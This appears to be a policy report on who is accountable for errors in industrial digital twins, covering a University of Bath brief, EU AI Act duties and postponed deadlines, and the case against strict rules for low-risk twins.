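In November 2026, the Institute for Policy Research at the University of Bath announced a policy brief, *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?* The brief draws on an event with experts from universities, industry and government, which was part of a fellowship project on buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites. SafeDT's *Safe Digital Twins for the Built Environment* describes the project as working closely with the UK's Department for Business and Trade.

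According to the university's announcement, the participants found that a twin is only as trustworthy as its data and models. They identified three risks: poor data, models that nobody checks against the real asset, and too much reliance on automated output. They also said that people who lack the skills to use a twin may trust it too much or too little. They saw these as failures of the whole system that better technology alone would not fix.

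The brief has recommendations for three groups:

- Government and standards bodies should set minimum data requirements and clarify legal and operational accountability. The strictest rules should apply where a wrong output could cost lives, cut off essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage.
- Asset owners should keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their models against the real assets.
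- Researchers, funders and professional bodies should develop practical safeguards and the mix of skills that twins require.

The findings are based on expert judgement, not accident counts, so they cannot show which risk causes the most harm. However, tests that used only the twin's own data often failed in the poisoning and sensor studies, which is good support for the advice to check models against real assets. The recommendation to owners is also closer to the parliamentary committee's view than it first seems, because an owner can be responsible for deciding to rely on a twin while its developer remains responsible for building it properly.

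### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Four of them bear directly on corrupted data:

| Duty | Main requirement | Example for the cooling loop |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | manage the origin, preparation and quality of training data | record the meter's calibration and every cleaning rule |
| Logging (Article 12) | record events automatically throughout the system's life | store the readings behind each forecast |
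| Human oversight (Article 14) | let people understand, override and stop the system | provide a stop control outside the twin |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | withstand errors and attacks, including data poisoning | test each new constant against an independent meter |

Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The organization using it, which the Act calls the deployer, must keep the logs it controls and assign competent people to oversee the system. An owner that builds its own twin can be both provider and deployer. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for the faulty meter, because logs from the beginning of March could be gone by the second week of September.

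Only some industrial twins are high-risk, including those that are safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to assist users or optimize performance do not qualify.

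The same twin might therefore escape the rules if it is sold to save pumping energy, but not if it is sold to warn of overheating. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that products that only optimize performance avoid automatic high-risk duties, provided their failure does not endanger health or safety. On that reading, an energy-saving twin that can slow the pump until the machinery overheats would be harder to exempt.

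The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main deadlines:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date belonged to the rules for systems already on the market. Other existing systems need not meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Refitting one constant would probably not count as a significant change, but replacing the formula with a neural network might.

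Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. A digital twin built into a pump could come under those requirements, while one that protects a city's water supply could come under the AI Act.

As of December 2026, the four duties in the table are therefore not yet binding on industrial twins. A weaker duty already applies, even to low-risk twins. Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. This requirement replaced a stricter one, under which companies had to ensure sufficient understanding.

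### The case against strict rules for low-risk twins

Strict rules can cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose a twin advises on the heating of a small office, and an ordinary thermostat keeps the rooms within a safe range. If the worst possible advice would waste £2,000 of gas a year, an annual audit costing £10,000 is not worth paying for, even if it catches every error.

Costs already discourage some organizations from using twins. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Digital Twins Policy Position Paper* lists initial cost and interoperability among the barriers. The EU's amending regulation acknowledges that delays to standards and national oversight bodies made the AI Act's burden heavier than expected. Rules that kept a useful twin out of a factory might also forgo safety benefits. *Digital Twins role in the future of product safety* (2026), from the UK's product safety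 regulator, OPSS, presents research on how twins could support safer products.

*Lack of digital twin policy as a barrier to sustainability* (2025) describes inconsistent policy and procurement as an obstacle for organizations that want to use twins to meet environmental goals. A small company could find a short, predictable set of requirements easier to meet than different demands from every customer.

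Deciding which twins are low-risk is harder. The provider's stated purpose is a weak guide, because an owner may start to rely on an energy-saving twin for warnings it was never meant to give. A better test is to assume that every number from the twin is wrong and ask what would happen to the equipment and the people near it. The office twin passes because of its thermostat. The cooling loop's twin could pass too, if it had no control link and the machinery had a separate shutdown system. The owner would need to repeat the test whenever someone put the twin to a new use, gave it a control link or removed the shutdown system.
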